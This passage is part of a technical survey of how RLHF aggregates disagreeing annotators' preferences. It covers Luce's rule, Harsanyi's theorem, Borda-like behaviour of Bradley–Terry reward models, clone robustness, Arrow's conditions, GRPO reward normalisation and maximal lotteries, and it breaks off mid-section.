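Setting α = 1 in the second formula gives the linear pool. Neither formula is defined at α = 0, so the ordinary mean of the scores and the geometric mean of the probabilities replace them there. According to the theorem that links the two formulas, if everyone chooses by Luce's rule and all their scores have a common lower bound, pooling the probabilities gives the same result as pooling the scores with the same α and then applying Luce's rule to the pooled scores.

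For α = 0, this is the identity derived above, which needs no common bound. For other values, the bound is not enough. The proof instead uses a common upper bound and then assumes that the total strength of the answers is equal for everyone, which does not follow from that bound. Suppose two people give three answers strengths of 9, 1, 1 and 1, 9, 9, so both people have the same highest score and the same lowest score. With α = 1, pooling the scores makes all three answers equally likely, but the linear pool gives the first 43.5% and the others 28.2% each. A developer could make the totals equal by adding a constant to each person's scores, but the right constant depends on the menu.

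The six axioms that Park and colleagues list for their rules include the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours a more equal distribution of the same total score. But only the rules with negative α satisfy it. The ordinary mean ranks scores of 1 and 1 equally with scores of 0 and 2, while the rule with α = 1 ranks 0 and 2 higher. So where the theorem holds, linear pooling favours answers that some people love over answers that everyone likes moderately.

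Very negative values of α let one person manipulate the result. In the paper's example, everyone gives the first of two answers a probability of 20% except one person, who gives it 60%. As α goes to minus infinity, the rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives to each answer and rescales, which yields 33% for the first answer. If the dissenter reports 87% instead, the result is 60%, which is what they wanted. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect of their reports on others, which makes honest reporting their best strategy.

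### When the model assumes Luce's rule and the population breaks it

A reward model gives each response one score, so its predictions obey Luce's rule, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), even if the population's choices do not. In one example from *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot guesses someone's favourite pet, and half the population prefers dogs. If the menu contains "dog", "cat" and "feline", half the people should still pick "dog", but a model that gives all three the same score predicts that only a third will.

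Suppose 60% of people like one kind of message, 40% like another, and nobody cares which message of their preferred kind they get. If every menu contains two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, each popular message gets 30% of the choices and the other gets 40%. Training matches these frequencies by scoring the less popular kind higher by log(4/3) ≈ 0.29. If every menu instead contains one message of each kind, training scores the popular kind higher by 0.41.

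Xu and colleagues prove that this failure is general in their model. With enough data, the final policy almost always produces the less popular kind if the share of people who like the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of places in menus containing both kinds. This happens because the penalty for leaving the reference policy becomes negligible as the dataset grows, so even a small lead in score decides the outcome. In their simulations, 60% of people liked the popular kind and the reference policy produced it 80% of the time. In mixed menus of four, the popular kind would fill about 66% of the places, more than its 60% support, so the less popular kind wins. In mixed menus of two, each kind always fills half the places, so the popular kind wins. The theorem also holds for direct preference optimisation.

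They also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with a single prompt: "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the annotators, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked one of its own answers in about 70% of cases, whatever the size of the menu. There were 800 training menus in each condition:

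- With one answer from each model, the reward model agreed with the annotators' choices in about 70% of test comparisons and almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher.
- With one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, agreement fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The single concise answer gets 30% of the choices, and the three informative ones share the other 70%, or about 23% each. Because this arithmetic is simple, real annotators with the same split in tastes should produce the same error. The experiment used simulated annotators and an extreme mix of answers, though the paper reports similar results for other prompts.

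Xu and colleagues suggest turning each choice from a larger menu into several pairwise comparisons, but warn that this may have its own flaws. Counting the chosen answer as beating each of the others doesn't help in this case. The concise answer beats three informative ones whenever it is chosen and loses to only one when it isn't, so over a hundred menus it would win 90 comparisons and lose 70.

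Some methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the diversity of people's preferences, treats the policy's own log-probabilities as scores. To match a 60–40 split, the policy must make each popular message 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. If there are 10 popular messages and 100 unpopular ones, it produces a popular one only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase them.

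### When a property survives averaging

A property survives every weighted average of scores exactly when the set of score functions that have it is convex, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Checking pairs is enough because a larger group can be averaged two people at a time. This test is little more than a restatement, but it often gives a quick answer.

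The score functions that rank a correct answer above an incorrect one form a convex set, because the average of two positive gaps is positive. Averaging scores therefore satisfies unanimity. It does not always preserve a strict preference between the two answers when people disagree about which is better. If one person scores the first answer a point higher than the second and another scores it a point lower, the average is a tie. Averaging also preserves additive separability but not ordinal separability.

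The same test works for the linear pool when applied to probabilities. Distributions in which two events are independent don't form a convex set, because independence sets one probability equal to the product of two others. Choice probabilities that obey Luce's rule don't form a convex set either. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, which averaging preserves, so this pool keeps Luce's rule in every menu, as well as Markov independence.

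Multiplying a person's scores by a positive number doesn't change how they rank responses, so it can't affect whether they have a property that depends only on that ranking. If such a property passes the test, it survives averaging whatever units each person's scores use. But when people disagree, the units affect which response wins.

### Harsanyi's argument for averaging scores

The main argument for averaging scores is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, such as a 50% chance of one response and a 50% chance of another. A policy is a lottery of this kind. The theorem has three premises:

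- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if everyone prefers one, so does the group.

Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

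The proof resembles Wagner's argument for the linear pool. Because the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, its utility for a lottery can depend only on the list of individual utilities. For each person and for the group, a fair coin toss between two lotteries has an expected utility halfway between theirs, and a biased coin gives the corresponding weighted average. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the premises nearly hold, so does the conclusion, which is useful because learned scores are never exact.

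One objection is that the group should care about fairness between people. Suppose two people with equal weight want different answers equally badly. A weighted sum scores always giving the first person's answer the same as tossing a coin between the two answers, but the coin toss seems fairer. A group that strictly prefers the coin toss to either answer for certain violates the second premise.

Averaging scores can also hide a very bad result for one person. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) raises this problem for averages of several reward models. If nine models give a response +1 and the tenth gives it −5, the mean is still positive. The paper proposes transforming the scores before averaging, so that improvements count for more below an acceptable threshold than above it.

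Applying a nonlinear transformation, such as a square root, to utilities before adding them can lead a group to overrule a unanimous preference, as Harsanyi's theorem implies. Suppose two people have utilities of 4 and 0 for one response, 0 and 4 for a second, and 1.9 each for a third. Both prefer a coin toss between the first two, which gives each an expected utility of 2, to the third. But if the group adds the square roots of their utilities, the coin toss scores 2 and the third response about 2.76, so the group chooses the third. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether one judges a policy by what each person can expect before it answers or by the answers people actually receive.

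A more basic problem for reward models is that annotators don't compare lotteries. Bradley–Terry scores come from how often people choose one definite response over another, and these scores may not be the utilities that would explain their choices under risk. Unless they are, the theorem supports averaging utilities but not reward scores.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes a second argument by Harsanyi, that all rational people would accept the sum of everyone's utilities if those utilities can be compared between people. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for principles that give priority to the worst off. These principles are closer to Park and colleagues' rule with a very negative α. Critics doubt that anyone can know what all rational people would accept.

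Lee and colleagues offer a different argument for the logarithmic pool. They count a member as better off if the pool raises the average log-probability that the member's own distribution gives to the outcome. With at least three outcomes, the logarithmic pool can sometimes make some members better off without making others worse off, which the linear pool can never do. For example, if two people both give one outcome 90%, but one gives the other two outcomes 6% and 4% while the other gives them 4% and 6%, the logarithmic pool gives the shared favourite 90.2%, and both people gain slightly. But a pool does better on this measure by concentrating on people's favourites, so the measure would not appeal to someone who wants a policy to preserve variety.

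### Decisive annotators count for more

Bradley–Terry scores are not comparable between people. An annotator who picks the short answer 99% of the time has a score gap of 4.6 points, and one who picks the long answer 60% of the time has a gap of 0.41. In a plain average, one annotator of the first kind outweighs eleven of the second. For someone who always makes the same choice, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so its size in practice depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

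An annotator's score gap between two responses can be large because they have a strong preference or because they choose consistently. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model from the assumption that annotators compare fixed values plus random errors, where the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. The scores then depend on the spread of the errors as well as on the values. A careful annotator with a mild preference can therefore have the same score gap as a careless one with a strong preference, and comparisons of responses alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

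Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because that is enough to pick the best one. This is true of a finished model but not of one that a developer intends to average with others. Tripling one person's scores leaves that person's ranking unchanged, but it can change which response has the highest average.

Fitting a single reward model to everyone's labels has the opposite bias. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two options. If 70% of people score the first option one point higher and 30% score it ten points lower, its mean score is 2.3 points lower. But 51% of labels favour the first option, because even someone with an extreme preference casts only one vote per comparison. The fitted model therefore ranks it first, and would do so however strongly the minority disliked it.

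They also prove a more general result for scores that are linear in a set of features, when the differences between the features of paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted model then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is their chance of choosing the first response. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when someone is undecided and about 0.01 when they are 99% sure, so decisive people get less weight. This may do little harm if decisiveness reflects consistency more than intensity.

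Aouad and colleagues treat it as a flaw and propose training the reward model to predict which response gets more votes, ignoring the margin. If people's scores are spread symmetrically around the mean, the majority prefers the response with the higher mean score, so the method ranks responses correctly. On simulated users modelled on real people, the method cut the rate of disagreement with the average preference from 12% to 8%. It wouldn't help in the two-option example, where opinion is lopsided and the majority favours the option with the lower mean.

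Averaging annotator-specific scores after correcting their scales requires more information than many datasets contain. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result that pairwise comparisons from a mixed population cannot reveal how preferences vary within it, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Even when the scores are available, someone has to choose how to correct the scales. Park and colleagues mention Nash bargaining, which multiplies the amounts by which each person's score exceeds their lowest score. Tripling one person's scores triples every product and leaves the pooled ranking unchanged, but the lowest score depends on which responses are in the menu.

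## Does the pooled comparison of two responses stay independent of the other responses?

If a developer averages the scores of several finished reward models, the order of two responses cannot depend on any others, because each response's average uses only its own scores. But most developers fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, and its scores depend on which responses the annotators compared. Choosing different responses to compare can reverse the order of two responses even if no annotator changes their mind about either.

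### Why a fitted reward model ranks by Borda score

Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five annotators prefer A to B. The Borda rule, a voting method, gives a response one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three annotators | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two annotators | 0 | 4 | 2 |
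| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Without C, A would have three points and B two. With C, B wins, although all five annotators rank C below B.

Bradley–Terry training behaves in the same way under idealised conditions. Assume that it can give each response any score without affecting the others, and that it knows the exact share of people, P(y ≻ z), who prefer each response y to each response z. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If the score of y rises slightly, the loss from its comparisons with z changes in proportion to

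σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z),

which is the difference between the win rate that the model predicts and the actual one. At the minimum of the loss, these differences must average to zero over the responses z that training compares with y. Therefore

average of P(y ≻ z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side increases with r(y) and depends on nothing else about y, so the response with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

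If training compares each pair in the example equally often, the best fit puts B about 0.31 points above A, and A about 1.24 points above C. The model then predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% do. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the best policy with β = 10 then produces B about 21 times as often as A.

The equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry and several later authors rediscovered it, all assuming that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Anderson and colleagues stated the result about rankings in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in 2024. The proof does not require the population to follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the result applies to annotators who disagree. The result also holds with the usual penalty on large scores.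 Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the right side, which still increases with r(y). However, a real network cannot set every score separately, and this restriction causes further failures, even of unanimity.

Whether A or B comes out ahead depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, A's win rate against either A or B is 10 percentage points higher than B's, but its win rate against C is 40 points lower. So A leads only if C makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses. That share depends on the language model that generated the responses and any filtering by the developer, not on what the annotators want.

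### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings. Suppose a dataset contains five responses that each paraphrase A or B, and one copy of C. C makes up a sixth of the responses, and A leads. If the developer adds one paraphrase of C, its share rises to two in seven and B takes the lead. The annotators have revealed no new preferences, since they feel the same about both versions of C.

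Voting theorists say that a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate does not affect the result. Nicolaus Tideman introduced the condition in 1987. Procaccia and colleagues adapt it to reward models, where the copies are rarely exact. Their version needs a measure of distance between responses, for example between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

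- The new response and the existing one receive scores within δ of each other.
- No response that was already there changes its score by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data match the true vote shares both before and after the addition, so sampling noise cannot cause a violation. Standard Bradley–Terry training fails the test. In the example with C, even an exact copy, at distance zero, reverses the order of A and B, so no ε is small enough to prevent this.

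Procaccia and colleagues repair the method by giving less weight to responses that have others close by. They assign each point in the space of possible responses to the nearest response in the dataset. A response's weight is the share of the space assigned to it, and the loss for each comparison is multiplied by the weights of both responses. In a square with responses at three of its corners, the weights are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. If a fourth response is added close to one of the 37.5% corners, the response at that corner keeps 2.5% and the new one gets about 39.5%. Their combined weight is 42%, so the other two responses lose only a little. They prove that if every annotator's scores change smoothly across the space, the weighted method is robust to approximate clones.

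Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on responses to a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and acted as three types of annotator, who placed different values on food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions of art did after near-duplicates were added. With the weighted method, the averages barely changed. The researchers constructed this case and say it does not show how common the problem is. Ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall into such distinct categories.

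The repair also depends on the measure of distance. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may have similar embeddings but opposite meanings, which would violate the smoothness assumption. The designer must also set the bounds of the space of possible responses, which affect every weight. The main experiment used a cube, and the paper reports similar results for other choices. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the designer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas in practice a response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first.

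Even with a perfect measure of distance, the comparison of A and B would still depend on C. The weighted method ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, so B still wins if A, B and C are quite different and have equal weights.

### Arrow's two kinds of independence

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, distinguish two conditions that discussions of voting often run together:

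- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: for a given menu, the group's ranking does not change if people change their minds about options outside the menu.
- Menu independence: removing options from the menu does not change the group's ranking of the ones that remain.

Menu independence is context-independence applied to a group. The Borda rule can satisfy either menu independence or independence from opinions about options outside the menu, depending on which options it counts. If it counts only the options in the current menu, opinions about other options don't affect the ranking, but removing C from the menu reverses A and B. If it always counts A, B and C, the ranking of A and B is the same for every menu, but it depends on opinions about C. For example, if the two annotators who rank the responses B, C, A moved C to last place, A would beat B by 8 points to 7, even though nobody had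 changed their mind about A and B.

A finished reward model gives a response the same score whatever other responses are on offer, so its scores satisfy menu independence. But those scores can depend on what annotators thought of responses that are no longer on offer.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any collection of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking. If there are at least three options, any such rule that satisfies unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives makes one person a dictator. Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow also assumes menu independence, because in his framework a single group ranking of all options determines the choice from every menu.

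A case with three people shows where the conflict comes from. Replace the ban on dictators with a stronger requirement, that the rule treats all people alike and all options alike. The group's view of two options can then depend only on how many people prefer each, so every two-to-one vote must have the same kind of result. Now suppose the three people have these rankings:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

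Voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one, which is a Condorcet cycle. The group's ranking is circular if the majority always prevails, and letting the minority always prevail only reverses the circle. The only remaining possibility is that every two-to-one vote results in a tie.

But ties lead to a contradiction when three people rank the responses A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to C, and two prefer C to B, so the group must rank A equal to C and C equal to B. It must then rank A equal to B, even though all three people prefer A to B.

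### Scaling each person's utilities

Knowing how strongly people feel is not enough to remove the conflict. Peitler and Schlag assume that everyone, including the group, ranks lotteries by expected utility, and prove that unanimity and equal treatment of people are still incompatible with the two kinds of independence. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it does not determine the weights.

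Their solution is to weaken one kind of independence at a time. They call an option comparable to a set of others if every person is indifferent between that option and some lottery over the set. Roughly, the option is neither better nor worse for anyone than everything else in the set. They then prove two theorems:

- If menu independence applies only to removing comparable options, and independence of irrelevant alternatives holds in full, the group must add up utilities after setting each person's worst option in the menu to 0 and best to 1.
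- If independence of irrelevant alternatives applies only to changes of mind about comparable options, and menu independence holds in full, the group must do the same with each person's worst and best among all possible options.

Both theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. For 10,000 annotators that is 20,004 options, and ordinary language allows far more responses than that.

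The proof determines the weights by using options that are each best for one person and worst for everyone else. If a menu contains one such option for each person, equal treatment implies that the group is indifferent among them, so each person's scaled utility must have the same weight. Adding these options to another menu doesn't extend anyone's range, so the weights must be equal there too.

The two kinds of scaling can give different results. Suppose two people each value responses A, B and C at 1, 0 and −9, and a third values them at 0, 1 and 0.5.

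| Scaling | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a menu of A and B | 2 | 1 | – |
| Within a menu of A, B and C | 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Adding C to the menu shrinks the first two people's preference for A over B from their whole scale to a tenth of it. The third person's preference for B over A still spans the whole scale, so B wins.

If the group scales scores using all possible options, including C, B wins whether or not C is on the menu, but the result then depends on how people value C. If the first two people valued C at −0.5 instead of −9, A would win by 2 to about 1.67. Adding the original numbers would avoid both problems, and A would always beat B by 2 to 1. However, this makes sense only if one point means the same for everyone.

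For annotator-specific reward models, the closest equivalent to scaling by all possible options would be to scale each model by its lowest and highest scores on a fixed set of reference responses. The ranking of new responses would then not depend on which of them appear together. But the choice of references would affect how much each person counts, and one absurd reference response could push someone's scores for the other responses close together, as C does here.

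### Normalising rewards within a group of samples

Reinforcement learning can make the comparison of two responses depend on the other responses again, after the reward models are finished. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of training language models, the policy produces a group of responses to the same prompt. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability.

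When there are several rewards, it matters whether they are normalised before or after they are added. Developers usually add the rewards and then normalise the total. This cannot change the ranking of responses within a group, because every total goes through the same subtraction and division. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. A final step normalises the sums across the whole training batch, which also leaves their ranking unchanged.

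Normalising first can reverse two responses when a third joins the group. Treat the three people in the previous example as three reward models with equal weight:

| Responses in the group | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Add, then normalise | 0.71 | −0.71 | – |
| A and B | Normalise, then add | 0.71 | −0.71 | – |
| A, B and C | Add, then normalise | 0.62 | 0.53 | −1.15 |
| A, B and C | Normalise, then add | 0.33 | 1.97 | −2.30 |

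(The table leaves out the final normalisation across the batch.) Adding first keeps A ahead in both groups, but the advantages still depend on C. B's advantage is negative without C and positive with it, so training would lower B's probability when C is absent and raise it when C is present.

*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the effect for hybrid trucks, where the objectives include fuel consumption, battery wear and emissions, but its algebra is general. Normalising each reward before combining them replaces its intended weight w with w/s, where s is the reward's standard deviation within the group, and the new weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the third reward model's weight is a third when the group contains A and B. Adding C raises it to about 85%, because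 C greatly increases the spread of the other two models' scores. The intended weights stay the same only if all rewards with positive weight have the same spread. The spread also changes as the policy learns, so the developer does not control the weights that training uses.

Normalising each reward before adding them still has advantages. Liu and colleagues consider two responses and two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing, adding first gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising first gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses the method so that the reward with the largest scale does not dominate. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) does so because a reward for correct formatting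 can quickly reach its maximum and mask the reward for accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another, compared with GRPO.

These gains show that the method can train better models on tasks with checkable answers, but not that it respects a chosen trade-off between people. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that two responses with the same weighted total can receive different advantages when the rewards are normalised separately before being added. It presents this as an improvement, because adding the rewards first discards information about each one. But if the total is meant to reflect how much each person's preferences count, two responses with equal totals should receive equal treatment.

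The choice resembles the one between Peitler and Schlag's theorems and a plain sum. If the rewards already share a common scale, adding them first preserves the intended weights. If their scales are arbitrary, they need some correction, but it need not come from the current group. *PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on decisions with several criteria, proves that if the bounds for scaling each criterion are fixed in advance, adding or removing options cannot change the order of the rest under its scoring method. In language-model training, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each response with past rewards for the same type of user, to stop normalisation from favouring some users over others. When rewards are either 0 or 1, ordinary GRPO gives each type of user influence in proportion to √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of responses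 that earn the reward. This factor is 0.5 when half the responses earn the reward and 0.3 when a tenth do.

### Training on majority labels

The share of people who prefer A to B does not depend on C. Other responses can affect the comparison when training has to summarise all such shares with one score per response. In a Condorcet cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no set of scores can respect every majority, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a result that even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Annotators who broadly agree will presumably produce fewer cycles.

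One way to respect majorities more often is to replace the vote share for each pair with the majority's choice before training. Xiao and colleagues prove that the reward model then ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each one beats by majority vote. This follows from the Borda theorem. If every vote share is either 1 or 0, a response's average share is just the proportion of its contests that it wins. With the five annotators, A beats both B and C, so it comes first with or without C. (When there is no cycle, the best-fitting scores are infinite, as they are for an annotator who always makes the same choice.)

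If a response beats every other by majority vote (a Condorcet winner), the Copeland rule ranks it first. The ranking of the other responses can still depend on the menu, and adding a clone can still change the result. In the three-person cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three tie with one win each. If everyone places a new response D, a slightly worse paraphrase of C, directly after C, B now wins two contests and A still wins one. The rule then ranks B above A, although two of the three people prefer A.

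Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why ordinary RLHF works well in practice. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair, which is common because labels are expensive. Each observed vote share is then 1 or 0, so ordinary training already follows the Copeland rule. This explanation is weaker than it sounds, because a single annotator's label may not match the majority preference of the population. Suppose that, for each pair of A, B and C, a separately drawn random member of the group of five provides the label. A, the majority's favourite, wins both its contests in only 36% of such datasets, while B wins both of its contests in 40% and the remaining 24% contain a cycle.

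### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another approach chooses a probability distribution over responses instead of a single ranking. The margin of y over z is P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). A maximal lottery is a distribution whose average margin against every other distribution is at least zero when one response is drawn from each. It is an optimal strategy in a zero-sum game where two players each choose a response and each player's score is the margin of their response over the other's. A maximal lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, and in the symmetrical three-person cycle each response gets a third.

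Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this idea to language models. It needs a model of pairwise preferences in place of a reward model, and looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from π to one from π′. For a fixed prompt and a finite set of responses, the solution is a maximal lottery, provided there is no penalty for leaving a reference policy.

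In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with ordinary RLHF on simulated voters who choose a favourite colour. Their main population has the same preferences as the five annotators, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. They generated 2,048 comparisons and trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a colour.

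| Population | Ordinary RLHF | Method based on maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Red, blue and green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| Three-colour cycle | Always green | About a third each |

Green's victory in the cycle was arbitrary, and another run might have produced a different colour.

In the second method, the policy produces several responses, and the reward for each is the average share of voters who prefer it to the others. This is a Borda score, but the opponents come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. At first, green appears often enough for red to score higher than blue. But green scores lowest, so the policy produces it less and less. Once green's share falls below 20%, blue scores higher than red and takes over.

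The experiment confirms the theory in a very simple setting. There were only three possible answers, neither method had a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and the method based on maximal lotteries looked up the vote shares in the dataset. The experiment does not test whether a learned preference model would be accurate enough to produce the same result for open-ended text.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives, which is true if Arrow's condition is extended to lotteries. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) does this by requiring that if everyone's preferences among lotteries over a certain set of options stay the same, so must the group's. It assumes that people prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better outcome, instead of comparing expected utilities.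 Under that assumption, only one rule satisfies the condition together with unanimity and equal treatment of people. This rule prefers the lottery with the positive average margin, and a maximal lottery is a best lottery according to it. If people maximised expected utility instead, Arrow's conditions and equal treatment would be compatible only when everyone divides the options into two levels, good and bad.

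The group's comparison of two lotteries therefore never depends on options outside them, but which lottery is best can depend on which other responses are available. In the three-person cycle, A and B each have a probability of a third, but if C is removed, A beats B and gets all the probability. This changes the odds of A to B, so maximal lotteries violate Luce's rule, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat as a separate condition. A maximal lottery always remains maximal when responses with zero probability are removed. When a new response is added, the lottery remains maximal if and only if the new response has no positive average margin against it. Green meets this condition in the colour experiment because blue beats it.

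Exact copies of a response don't affect the total probability that a maximal lottery gives to that answer, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however similar they are. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner, and a paraphrase of A is added that also beats every other response. If 50.1% of people prefer the paraphrase to A, all of A's probability moves to the paraphrase. This does little harm when the two wordings are equivalent, since users get the same answer, but it makes the policy sensitive to tiny errors in the preference model.

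Maximal lotteries also do well when methods are judged by the average score they achieve. Suppose every annotator has true scores between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley–Terry model in which η multiplies the score differences. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on the ratio of the best possible average score to the one a method achieves. When η is large, the worst-case ratio for ordinary RLHF without a penalty is at least about η and at most proportional to η². For maximal lotteries it is at most about η/2, and no method that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee a lower ratio. Nash learning keeps this guarantee with a penalty when compared with policies that stay as close to the reference policy as it does.

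### Should the other responses matter?

Peitler and Schlag argue that a group should sometimes take other options into account when it compares two, and they borrow an example from David Pearce. Someone must choose between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x, so any rule that considers only the majority's preference between x and y will choose x. The person choosing can also look at how the children rank four unavailable outcomes, in each of which a different one of the first four dies and all the others get 1,001 toys each. Comparisons with these outcomes show that the extra toy matters very little to the four and that survival matters enormously to the fifth.

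If each child's utilities are scaled across all six outcomes, x has a total of 4 and y nearly 5. But the context has to include how strong the preferences are. If every child cares only about their own toys and survival, the Borda rule, applied to the same six outcomes, still chooses x over y by 14 points to 5, because it counts only how many outcomes each child ranks below x and below y.

Borda scores can still carry some information about how strongly annotators feel. In the original five-annotator example, the two who prefer B to A also place C between them, which may mean they feel strongly, while the other three rank A and B next to each other. Donald Saari and Eric Maskin have both weakened Arrow's condition so that the number of options ranked between two others can count. Halpern and colleagues add that the Borda rule tends to favour compromises over responses that please a narrow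 majority and displease everyone else, although critics say this rewards blandness. For reward models, the number of responses between two others is an unreliable measure of strength because it depends on how many paraphrases the language model happened to produce. Scores against a fixed, varied set of reference responses, or direct questions about strength, would be better evidence.

The menu can also change what an option means. In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket but takes an apple when there are two, because that leaves one for somebody else. Similarly, when a user will see several responses at once, a second copy of a good answer adds nothing. Developers sometimes reward responses for differing from the others in their group, which makes the reward depend on the menu by design.

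GRPO can cancel a bonus meant to make responses differ. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a group of two responses, a bonus for the difference between them raises both rewards equally, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. In larger groups, less than half of the bonus's proper weight remains. Gao and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to match the spread of human answers to survey questions, using two responses per question and a penalty for identical answers. With GRPO, the model converged on the most common answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. When they instead credited each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08.

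## Does separability across features survive?

Any weighted average of scores preserves additive separability, where a score is the sum of one term for each feature. Averaging may not preserve ordinal separability, where the preferred version of a feature never depends on the other features. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons can also remove ordinal separability. Majority voting on each pair of responses preserves it, but the resulting preferences may be circular.

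### Averaging scores

Suppose person i's score for a response with features y₁, …, yₘ is

rᵢ(y) = rᵢ₁(y₁) + … + rᵢₘ(yₘ).

With weights wᵢ, the average score is

Σ wᵢrᵢ(y) = Σ wᵢrᵢ₁(y₁) + … + Σ wᵢrᵢₘ(yₘ),

where each sum runs over people. Every term on the right depends on only one feature, so the average is additive.

For the average score to be additive, people's scores must be additive in the same features, though people may disagree about the value of every feature. Suppose one person values many facts and few words, while another values many facts and a high ratio of facts to words. Each person's score is additive in their own two features, but the average is not additive in either pair.

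Ordinal separability has no such proof. Suppose an open-ended prompt allows technical or casual answers, each long or short, and two annotators score them as follows:

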